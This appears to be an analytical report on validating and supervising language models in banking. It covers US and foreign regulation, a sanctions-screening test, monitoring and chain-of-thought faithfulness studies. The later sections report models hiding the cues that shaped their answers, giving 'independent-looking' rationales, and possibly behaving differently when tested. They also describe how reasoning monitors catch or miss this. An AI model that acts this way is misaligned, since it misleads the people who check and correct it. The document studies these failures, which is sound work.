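The agencies are waiting because generative AI is changing quickly, and detailed rules written for this year's models might not suit next year's. According to Quartz, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk management frameworks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that the agencies' silence does not relieve banks of the duty to face the risks. The pace of change is a good reason to leave out detailed tests but a poor reason to leave out effective challenge, which is general enough to have lasted through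 fifteen years of changes in modelling. The agencies could have kept that principle for generative AI and dropped the rest.

### What examiners can ask for and what they can require

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the missing rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

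In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were raising AI in routine examinations. By October they were stepping up their efforts, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published its own examination questions, document lists and risk tiers in September, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

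These tools help an examiner discover that a bank is not challenging its language models, but in 2026 federal examiners lost some of their power to make banks change. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that gives "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding definition. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices* gives the rule's effective date as 2 November, two days before the OCC framework appeared. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

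The rule limits when examiners can issue formal findings, called Matters Requiring Attention. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) explains that an examiner may issue one only if a bank has violated a banking law or regulation, or if its conduct departs from prudent standards and has caused, or could cause, material financial harm. For a lesser weakness, the examiner can make only a "supervisory observation". According to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026), the bank does not have to correct the weakness or tell its board about it, and the examiner may not formally track whether the bank corrects it.

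A bank's staff might approve a language model's recommendations without reading them. If the recommendations concern large commercial loans, an examiner could probably argue that material financial harm is possible. If they concern replies to complaints, the financial harm is likely to be small, however badly the bank treats its customers, and the examiner would need to find a breach of the law. Without one, the bank can hear the examiner's objections and change nothing, so the examiner lacks influence by the doctrine's test.

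Jones Day describes the new definition as a move away from subjective standards towards material financial risk. Supporters see an advantage in this, since banks that spend less effort on minor findings may have more left for serious ones. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. The critics have the better case on language models, because the harm from a weak challenge process is hard to demonstrate before a loss, and a supervisor who waits for the loss cannot prevent it.

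### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Other supervisors have been more willing to treat AI as a model like any other. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model names AI and machine learning methods and refers to "results", where the US definition requires quantitative estimates. Prose can be a result, so a bank would struggle to argue that a language model falls outside this definition. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and OSFI asks institutions to match their controls to each model's risk.

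In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use internal models for their capital requirements. The authority borrowed much of the 2011 US definition of a model but allowed the output to be qualitative. It kept effective challenge as part of independent validation, and expects whoever approves a model to make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The statement was not written with language models in mind, so a bank still has to work out for itself how to validate one.

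Singapore has taken a different route from both. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how material each one is, and apply controls from development to retirement. The proposal resembles the OCC's framework in content but is meant for financial institutions, whereas the OCC wrote its framework for examiners and told banks they need not measure themselves against it.

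## Validating a language model that reviews sanctions alerts

Banks must not serve people or organisations on government sanctions lists, so their software compares the names of customers and payees with those lists. Because one name can have many spellings, the software raises an alert whenever two names look alike, and almost all alerts are false matches. A junior employee, the level-1 analyst, checks each alert against a written policy and either discounts it, which clears the customer, or escalates it to an investigator. An unnecessary escalation wastes some of the investigator's time, but wrongly discounting an alert can put the bank in breach of the law.

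Reviewing sanctions alerts is repetitive and follows rules, so it is an obvious job for a language model that reads each alert and drafts a decision with reasons. The journal article *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* describes a real validation of a language model meant to reduce sanctions alerts. It extends the principles of the 2011 US guidance with measures of how much the answers change with the wording of the prompt, how stable they are and how well they agree with human judgment. It reports that a larger share of the flagged cases were real matches (better precision) and that decisions were easier to audit. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, counted both false positives and false negatives on public data.

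### A test on 12,200 invented customers

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, took 7,103 entries for individuals from the UK and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 customers to screen against them. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed persons, most of them under altered names: an alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman), a changed word order or a typing error. The other 11,000 were not listed, but they included namesakes of listed persons with a different date of birth, and people with the same date of birth as a listed person and a similar-looking surname. The alerts came from fuzzy matching, a standard method that scores how alike two strings of letters are.

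Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then decided each alert under a 291-word policy. The policy allowed them to discount an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, which meant either a date of birth that conflicted with every listed date or a different name. Small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, and variant spellings of a name did not qualify. Each model returned assessments of the name and the date, a decision and a reason. As a benchmark, Huyut wrote a simple rule that discounted an alert only if the dates conflicted under the policy.

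| Method | Innocent customers escalated (of 1,653) | Listed persons missed (of 1,097) | Missed because it saw a date conflict | Missed because it saw a different name | Missed despite a correct assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 86 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

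The models saved investigators a lot of work, and Gemma cut unnecessary escalations by 98 per cent. But each model let through about 2 per cent of the listed persons whom the rule would have escalated. The models were fairly small and had written reasoning switched off, and larger ones may do better.

### Conceptual soundness when nobody can see the training data

A validator can still ask whether the design suits the use, and part of this design does not. Ordinary code can compare two dates without error, whereas the models got the status of the dates right in a little over 98 per cent of alerts. But a similarity score cannot distinguish a variant of a surname from a different surname that looks like it, and most of the work the models saved came from making this distinction. Huyut therefore suggests letting code compare the dates and the model judge only the name, with a further automatic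 check that the decision agrees with the model's own assessments.

Huyut did not test this design, but judging by the causes of the misses, the date calculation and the consistency check would probably have caught 47 of the 62 in the table. In the remaining 15, the model mistook a variant of a name for a different name, and a person would have to find those.

The training data are harder to validate, because nobody can check them the way a validator checks a scorecard's sample of past borrowers. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Wells Fargo staff, calls it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of so much data. It recommends that validators examine what the bank controls, including the choice of model, the prompt, the settings and any examples the bank used for further training.

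This is a reasonable substitute, but it is worse than what it replaces. A model's training data may contain few Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and a test like Huyut's can reveal the resulting weakness. The training data may also include the sanctions lists and news reports about the people on them, and a test on old entries will then overstate the model's accuracy. A validator can guard against this by testing the model on people whom governments added to the lists after its training ended.

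Validators also need to test the older fuzzy matching software, because it can miss more listed persons than the language model does. Across all the name types, it failed to find 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, several times as many as any of the language models missed. It raised no alert for 31 per cent of the listed persons with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that software can compare them in other ways, raised the detection of those spellings only from 69 to 74 per cent.

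### Outcomes analysis without outcomes

A borrower's default shows up in the bank's records, but when a bank wrongly discounts an alert, usually nothing happens, and the customer has every reason to keep quiet. The bank may learn of the mistake years later from an official investigation, or it may never find out.

The outcome of an escalated alert is the investigator's decision. A record of these decisions includes all of the model's unnecessary escalations but none of the alerts it wrongly discounted. A bank that judged models on this record alone would favour one that escalated only the most obvious matches, because nearly all its escalations would be justified.

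The usual replacement is a set of invented cases with known answers. These cases need challenging too, as Huyut found. Before the main test, Huyut had decided that a model would pass if its miss rate, with allowance for chance, exceeded the rule's by no more than 2 percentage points. All three models passed. Huyut then investigated the rule's misses, because the rule should not have had any. The program that invented "minor" date discrepancies had turned 21 of them into real conflicts. The rule had correctly discounted these customers, but the test had counted the discounts as errors. Once Huyut removed these customers, none of the models passed.

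A validator who accepted the first result would have approved three models because of a mistake in the test data. In the pilot, two such customers had raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8 per cent, but Huyut did not investigate this warning at the time. The rule was useful mainly because its correct behaviour was known in advance, so any miss pointed to a fault in the test.

Free text is also difficult to validate because, while the policy determines whether a discount is right, a good explanation can take many forms. The Wells Fargo paper recommends scoring text separately for qualities such as completeness, factual accuracy and fluency. Human scoring is expensive, so banks will want software or another language model to do much of it. The paper advises comparing a sample of the automatic scores with human judgments to find out how often they are wrong.

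Testers can need judgment even to decide which part of a response is the model's answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave a model a borrower whose debt payments were 40 per cent of income, along with rules that made this a medium risk. Under one prompt, some responses began with "High risk", then worked through the figures and corrected the classification. Those responses are wrong if the tester counts the first classification, but every response to that prompt is right if the tester counts the final one. Software that reads only the first line would act on the wrong answer, so the tester has to read the output the same way the bank's system does.

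A good explanation can also accompany a bad decision. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen's assessment of the name and date required escalation, but it discounted the alert. An analyst who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. The validator therefore has to score decisions and reasons separately, and then check that they agree.

### Benchmarking against simpler methods

Benchmarking carries over to language models better than the other elements because it only requires running a second method on the same cases. The Wells Fargo paper recommends comparing with a simpler method to see whether the language model is worth the added complexity.

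How well language models compare with simpler methods depends heavily on the benchmark. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared language models with fuzzy matching on organisation names and street addresses. Each model judged 2,756 pairs. On average, the larger models produced 92 per cent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 per cent more true ones. In Huyut's test, however, language models reduced the workload but missed listed persons whom a simple rule escalated.

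The two results are compatible. Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve, tested only whether two strings referred to the same thing, which language models are good at judging. Their test had no dates of birth, and they left out individuals' names because the lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. Huyut's rule could use dates, which settle many cases with certainty. A bank that relied on the Federal Reserve study to approve a model for level-1 decisions would be using evidence about a different task.

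Allen and Hatfield also propose using exact and fuzzy matching to resolve the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the running time of the larger models by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. It would also make validation easier by leaving fewer drafts to check.

### Repeated sampling and prompt variation

A language model might escalate an alert in one run and discount it in the next, so Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat each answer as one draw from a distribution. To estimate that distribution, the tester fixes the prompt and settings, runs the same case many times in fresh sessions, sorts the answers into categories and counts them. The tester then changes one thing in the prompt, repeats the runs and measures how much the distribution changes.

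One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose a model escalates an alert in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 75 of 100 after the tester rewrites the customer's name in capitals. The shares of escalations and discounts have each changed by 0.15, so the distance is half of 0.30, or 0.15. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical and 1 if they had no answer in common. Capital letters should make no difference, so a distance of 0.15 would be a fault if it is too large to be due to chance. A tester could also change only the customer's nationality, since Huyut's policy did not accept a different nationality alone as grounds for a discount.

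In the borrower example, Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried five wordings of the question, with 100 runs at each setting. The answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the debt ratio before answering was not enough to fix the errors, and some clarifications made the results worse. A bank should therefore treat a change of prompt as a change of model and retest the system.

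The method can also measure how well a control works. When asked for the best album ever, the same model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. When the prompt added that the user disliked this album, the share fell to zero at the lowest temperature tested and to 4 per cent at the higher ones. Instructing a sanctions model never to discount an alert on nationality alone might work equally well and still fail in a few cases out of a hundred.

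A sample of runs can miss rare failures. Even if 100 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. A model can also make the same error every time, such as discounting a listed person in all 100 runs. Huyut ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the variation, and they still missed listed persons. Validators need cases with known answers to find these consistent errors, because repetition only reveals the cases on which a model's answers vary.

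### What human review catches in a month

Once the model is in daily use, the bank must decide how many drafts people should check. Suppose, for illustration, that the model drafts 10,000 decisions a month and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are flawed. The 2 per cent is a share of all drafts, so it cannot be compared with Huyut's miss rates, which are shares of the listed persons.

If reviewers read a random 5 per cent of the 10,000 drafts, they see 500, about 10 of them flawed. If they detect 60 per cent of the flawed drafts they read, they find 6 and 194 remain. Reading all 10,000 takes twenty times the work, and they find 120 flawed drafts but still miss 80, two-fifths of the total.

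A small random sample therefore catches few flaws, but it can help to estimate how common they are. Suppose reviewers check 300 drafts and find nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of drafts is flawed and reviewers never miss a flaw, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the bank can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher. If reviewers catch only 60 per cent of flaws, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.6*p*)³⁰⁰, and the upper limit rises to about 1.7 per cent, or about 170 flawed drafts a month.

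This calculation requires the reviewers' detection rate, which the bank can measure by planting drafts with known flaws among the real ones. A small number of planted drafts gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted flaws, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent.

Targeting the sample better helps more than modestly enlarging it. Huyut argues that reviewers should sample the alerts the model discounts, because investigators will look at the escalated ones anyway. From July 2027, EU law will also require meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions about customers, and a model that sends fewer alerts to people reduces their involvement in decisions to discount. Simple automatic checks can pick out suspicious cases among the discounted alerts. A random 5 per cent sample of Qwen's drafts would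 probably have included only one of its 24 misses, whereas comparing each decision with the model's own assessments would have flagged 17.

### Monitoring in place of one-off validation

Breeden (2025), who heads an analytics firm and an international association of model risk managers, argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that continuous monitoring must replace pre-deployment validation as the main safeguard. He still considers validation necessary, but says a model that passes every check may fail weeks later when a customer asks something no tester thought of. Sharma (2026) likewise warns in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that periodic checks lose some of their value if a model's behaviour can change materially between them.

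The weights of most deployed language models stay fixed until someone updates them, so Breeden overstates part of his case when he describes the models as learning continuously from new data. A bank still has reason enough to monitor a sanctions model, because governments add names to the lists, the bank takes on new kinds of customer, staff edit the prompt, and a vendor may replace the model.

A vendor's update is the most awkward of these changes, because the bank may not control its timing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats any change of model version as a trigger for new validation. Huyut's results support this. The three models did the same job under the same policy but failed for different reasons, so a successful validation of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can choose when to update.

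Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping the original response distributions and repeating the runs at intervals to catch unannounced changes. The tester compares each new distribution with the previous one and also with the first, because a slow drift can look harmless at every step. The test set also has to be large enough to reveal a real change. If a model's miss rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a set of 100 listed persons will show about four misses instead of two, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 listed persons, the misses rise from about 20 to about 40, which would very seldom happen by chance.

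Many banks plan to rely on people to watch the outputs, and Breeden calls this one of the great fallacies in current discussions of oversight. He cites psychological research on three weaknesses of human monitors. Their attention declines when they watch for long periods. They miss rare targets more often than common ones, as researchers found with newly trained airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. They also show automation bias, coming to trust a system too much after seeing it perform well.

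If he is right, the 60 per cent detection rate in the example depends on how common flawed drafts are. Suppose a better model reduces the flawed drafts from 200 a month to 20, and reviewers still read everything. A reviewer now meets one flawed draft in 500 instead of one in 50. If the detection rate falls to 30 per cent as a result, the number of flaws that get through drops from 80 to 14, a smaller improvement than the tenfold reduction in flawed drafts.

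Breeden proposes letting a second language model do the first reading. Compliance staff write specific assertions that must be true of an acceptable output. The second model checks sampled outputs against each assertion and sends doubtful outputs to a person. For a sanctions draft, one assertion might be that the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry. Breeden accepts that a model asked a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical, may share the biases of the model it checks. He argues that specific assertions solve this.

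Specific questions should help, but Huyut's test suggests they may not be enough. The policy stated explicitly that minor date discrepancies were not conflicts, yet DeepSeek treated them as conflicts in 18 of its 21 misses. A second model with the same weakness could read the assertion correctly and still make the same mistake in applying it. Code should check any assertion about something it can calculate, such as the difference between two dates.

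Monitoring also achieves nothing if the bank cannot act on the results. Breeden wants banks to decide in advance what error levels will make them disconnect a model, and to keep a fallback ready. Otherwise managers will be under pressure to leave a faulty model running. In the sanctions example, if an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing 10,000 alerts a month takes about 1,670 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. A bank that has dismissed those employees cannot easily switch the model off, so its validators lose much of their influence even if they keep their formal authority.

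### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, argue that even good review cannot protect against irreversible harm. They consider an AI agent that can cause both recoverable and irreversible harm. The bank can review the agent's actions, make them easier to reverse, or make some of them impossible for the agent to take. Their argument assumes that review and reversibility have no effect on the irreversible harm.

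The risk measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which for financial losses means the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Let *p* be the probability of an irreversible event in an episode and *θ* the least that such an event can cost. The expected shortfall is then at least *θ* × min(1, *p*/0.01), however much the bank spends on review. In the illustration, *p* is about 0.59 per cent and *θ* is $50,000. Irreversible events are frequent enough to fill 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, so the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. The bank's limit in the example is $2,500, and the risk can fall below it only if the bank prevents irreversible events.

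The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge is a claim about how a particular system works that the bank must defend case by case. A bank can use the theorem to work out how effective its reviewers would have to be. If review can stop an irreversible action with probability *q*, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − *q*. With *q* at 60 per cent, the minimum is still about $11,800, nearly five times the limit. Review would have to stop about 92 per cent of these actions to bring the minimum within the limit. In their simulation, most such events cost more than $50,000 and the expected shortfall is about $148,000, so review would have to stop about 98 per cent.

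Whether the assumption holds for sanctions alerts depends on when the review takes place. If discounting an alert releases the payment immediately, the money has gone before anyone opens the draft, and reviewing a sample the next day can only show how many payments were wrongly released. If the payment waits for a person's approval, a reviewer who notices the flaw can stop it. Opening an account is an intermediate case, since the bank can freeze the account later but may already have broken the law.

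Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean withholding a permission from the agent or sending the irreversible action through a separate process with its own authorisation. A bank could let the model draft every decision but require human approval for a payment unless code confirms that the dates of birth conflict. This version of Huyut's date rule would have stopped every listed person who triggered an alert in that test, but it would have sent 298 innocent customers for human review, compared with 7 for Gemma. The extra work is probably worth it for payments, because the bank cannot get the money back.

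Nagaraj and Lee also reinterpret validation as effective challenge, with validators acting as an adversary who searches for the easiest way to make the system fail. The three conditions for effective challenge still apply, with influence meaning the authority to block deployment. The most dangerous attack need not be the most extreme one. In their simulation, moderately worsening several conditions at once broke every risk limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, while no single change broke them all.

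This suits sanctions screening, where some of the people on the lists are trying to evade it. They can easily change the spelling of a name, and in Huyut's test one legitimate kind of respelling got 31 per cent of names past the fuzzy matching. A validator who tests only the spellings on the official list has not tried the easiest attack.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn that a language model may detect a test and behave differently during it, a difficulty bank validators have not had to face. They call for realistic tests on cases the developers have not seen. In a sanctions system, validators could place alerts for invented customers in the live queue, with nothing to distinguish them from real ones.

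## Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

A validator can check a credit scorecard's documentation against its code. If the documentation lists ten characteristics and the code uses an eleventh, the documentation is wrong, even if the scores have looked sensible. A validator can't check a language model's written reasoning this way, because there is no readable code behind it.

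Researchers therefore compare the written reasoning with the model's behaviour to test whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. They change something in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or use the reasoning to predict the model's next answer. Many authors skip such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

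Editing the reasoning comes closest to testing documentation against code. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, the other eighteen probably justify a conclusion it had already reached. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the results for Anthropic's Claude models varied substantially from task to task.

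The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) gives a model reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model whose answers follow its reasoning should then answer wrongly. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found a correlation of 0.09 between a model's accuracy and how faithfully its answers follow the reasoning, too small to distinguish from zero. A bank therefore can't conclude from a model's record of correct answers that its stated reasons produce them.

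### The hint experiment

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a method that Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the question changed. The tester then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. The mention rate is the share of switched cases in which it does.

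Suppose a bank tests 1,000 loan files this way, using a note that the branch manager expects a refusal as the cue. The note turns 80 approvals into refusals, and 20 of the 80 explanations (25 per cent) mention it. The other 60 cite falling sales or thin margins. A reader could not tell from one of those 60 explanations alone that the note had changed the decision. They would have to compare the runs with and without the note.

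According to Young, Turpin and colleagues attributed answers to authority figures or arranged worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the design, although it argues that people have made too much of the results. If the answer depended only on the reasoning, a cue that left no trace in the reasoning could not affect the answer. The cues did affect the answers, so some of their influence must have bypassed the written reasoning.

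Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Older models probably did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues much more often than models without that training, but cautioned that this does not make them highly faithful.

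Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Mention rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was 35.5 per cent for the kind the models mentioned least. A bank that measures the rate for one cue on one model therefore learns little about other cues or models.

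Some of the variation comes from the scoring. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4 per cent of the explanations as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to catch what the search missed raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The figure was 69.7 per cent when a single model applied a stricter test, whether the hint carried any weight in the reasoning. For one of the 12 models, the scoring methods differed by more than 30 percentage points. Mention rates are therefore worth comparing only within a study.

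Which text the tester reads matters even more. A reasoning model writes its working first and then an answer, which usually includes a short explanation. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Bank staff mostly read the answers. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers of leading models are often reluctant to release the raw working, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The paper recommends giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, but its examples do not include a customer's own validators. Even Apollo Research, which professionally tests models for deception, had no access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an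 earlier OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, and any prose account of it has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of an explanation because it omits a hint. But the objection is less useful to a challenger, because the omitted hint changed the answer. If a scorecard's documentation left out the characteristic that decided 80 applications, a validator would not excuse the omission as mere incompleteness.

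### Contradictions without a planted cue

A planted hint is artificial, and a model might describe its reasoning faithfully when it answers ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two names. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina.

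Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat. In one of those 198 runs it reasoned, correctly, that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered No in 126 of 200 runs when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, although the correct answer is Yes. In one of those 126 runs it did not compare hemispheres and instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks tolerable on its own, and the inconsistency becomes clear only when the two are compared.

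The full test had 4,834 pairs and 15 leading models of the time, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards Yes or No on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model left out most of the hints in Chen's experiment, so a model that seldom contradicts itself can still omit what influenced its answer.

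The contradiction is better established than its cause. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reach different answers by genuinely reasoning from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they found signs of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, but they call this evidence preliminary.

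Banks could use the method on their own tasks. A tester can ask the model which of two borrowers is the greater risk, then ask again with the names reversed. Contradictory answers are a fault whichever borrower is riskier, so the test works even if the bank never learns the outcome.

### Results on the models of 2026

Newer models still leave easy hints out of their written reasoning. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer, and planted a wrong answer as a hint in the data surrounding the question. Every model chose the planted answer more often than it did without the hint, and much of the time its reasoning did not mention the hint.

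The main measure is the share of questions on which a model follows the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it picks that answer without the hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and only 3 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often, but GPT-5.5, which followed them less, was the most likely to leave them out of its reasoning.

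Dhoot and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its published training stages. After training on example responses, it followed more hints than at any other stage but also disclosed them most openly. It often worked out the right answer, wrote that the hint conflicted with it, and said it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one, OLMo-3 followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the planted answer and present this as its own work. Training a model to give preferable responses may therefore make its explanations more convincing and less informative, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

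OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted the model's answers, but its written reasoning gave what OpenAI describes as an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's reasoning revealed the influence less well than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even when the two models wrote at similar length. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a challenger should read both the reasoning and the final answer when both are available.

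The trend varies. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. They also report that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that no single test detects every form of unfaithfulness. A bank therefore cannot yet compare vendors on faithfulness.

### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

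The best defence of written reasoning concerns hard tasks. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from most of the leading laboratories argue that the text can be useful evidence without being a complete account. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing.

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. The model can send a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones only by writing a token and reading it again. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for the layers must therefore pass through the text. The model also tends to reason in writing on easier tasks, though it does not have to. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text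 may still omit relevant reasoning, and that new designs could remove the need to reason in writing.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test of this idea on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected mathematics problems that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, then gave the model a clue to the answer. A correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation. In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps.

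METR used a relaxed standard for faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this text as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the story about the dream is false. This standard is reasonable if the purpose is to detect that the model copied its answer.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether there had been one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and correctly found no clue in 96.2 per cent of those without. If 50 of 1,000 answers relied on a clue, a detector this accurate would find nearly all 50 and raise about 36 false alarms. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which the models often failed to mention. But clues are probably easier to detect in mathematics than in lending decisions.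 When a model answers a very hard problem without a proper derivation, the gap is conspicuous. Written reasons for refusing a loan rarely have such a gap, because most firms have some weakness to cite.

The later models fit the same pattern. When Dhoot and colleagues replaced the easy hint with one that required a calculation, GPT-5.5's excess rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell from 38 points to 5, and the excess for most models fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 kept following the hard hints but almost always said so. The experiment cannot show whether the other models failed to work out the hint or worked it out and did not use it.

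How hard a task must be before a model needs written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed it for long multiplication, but it raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points.

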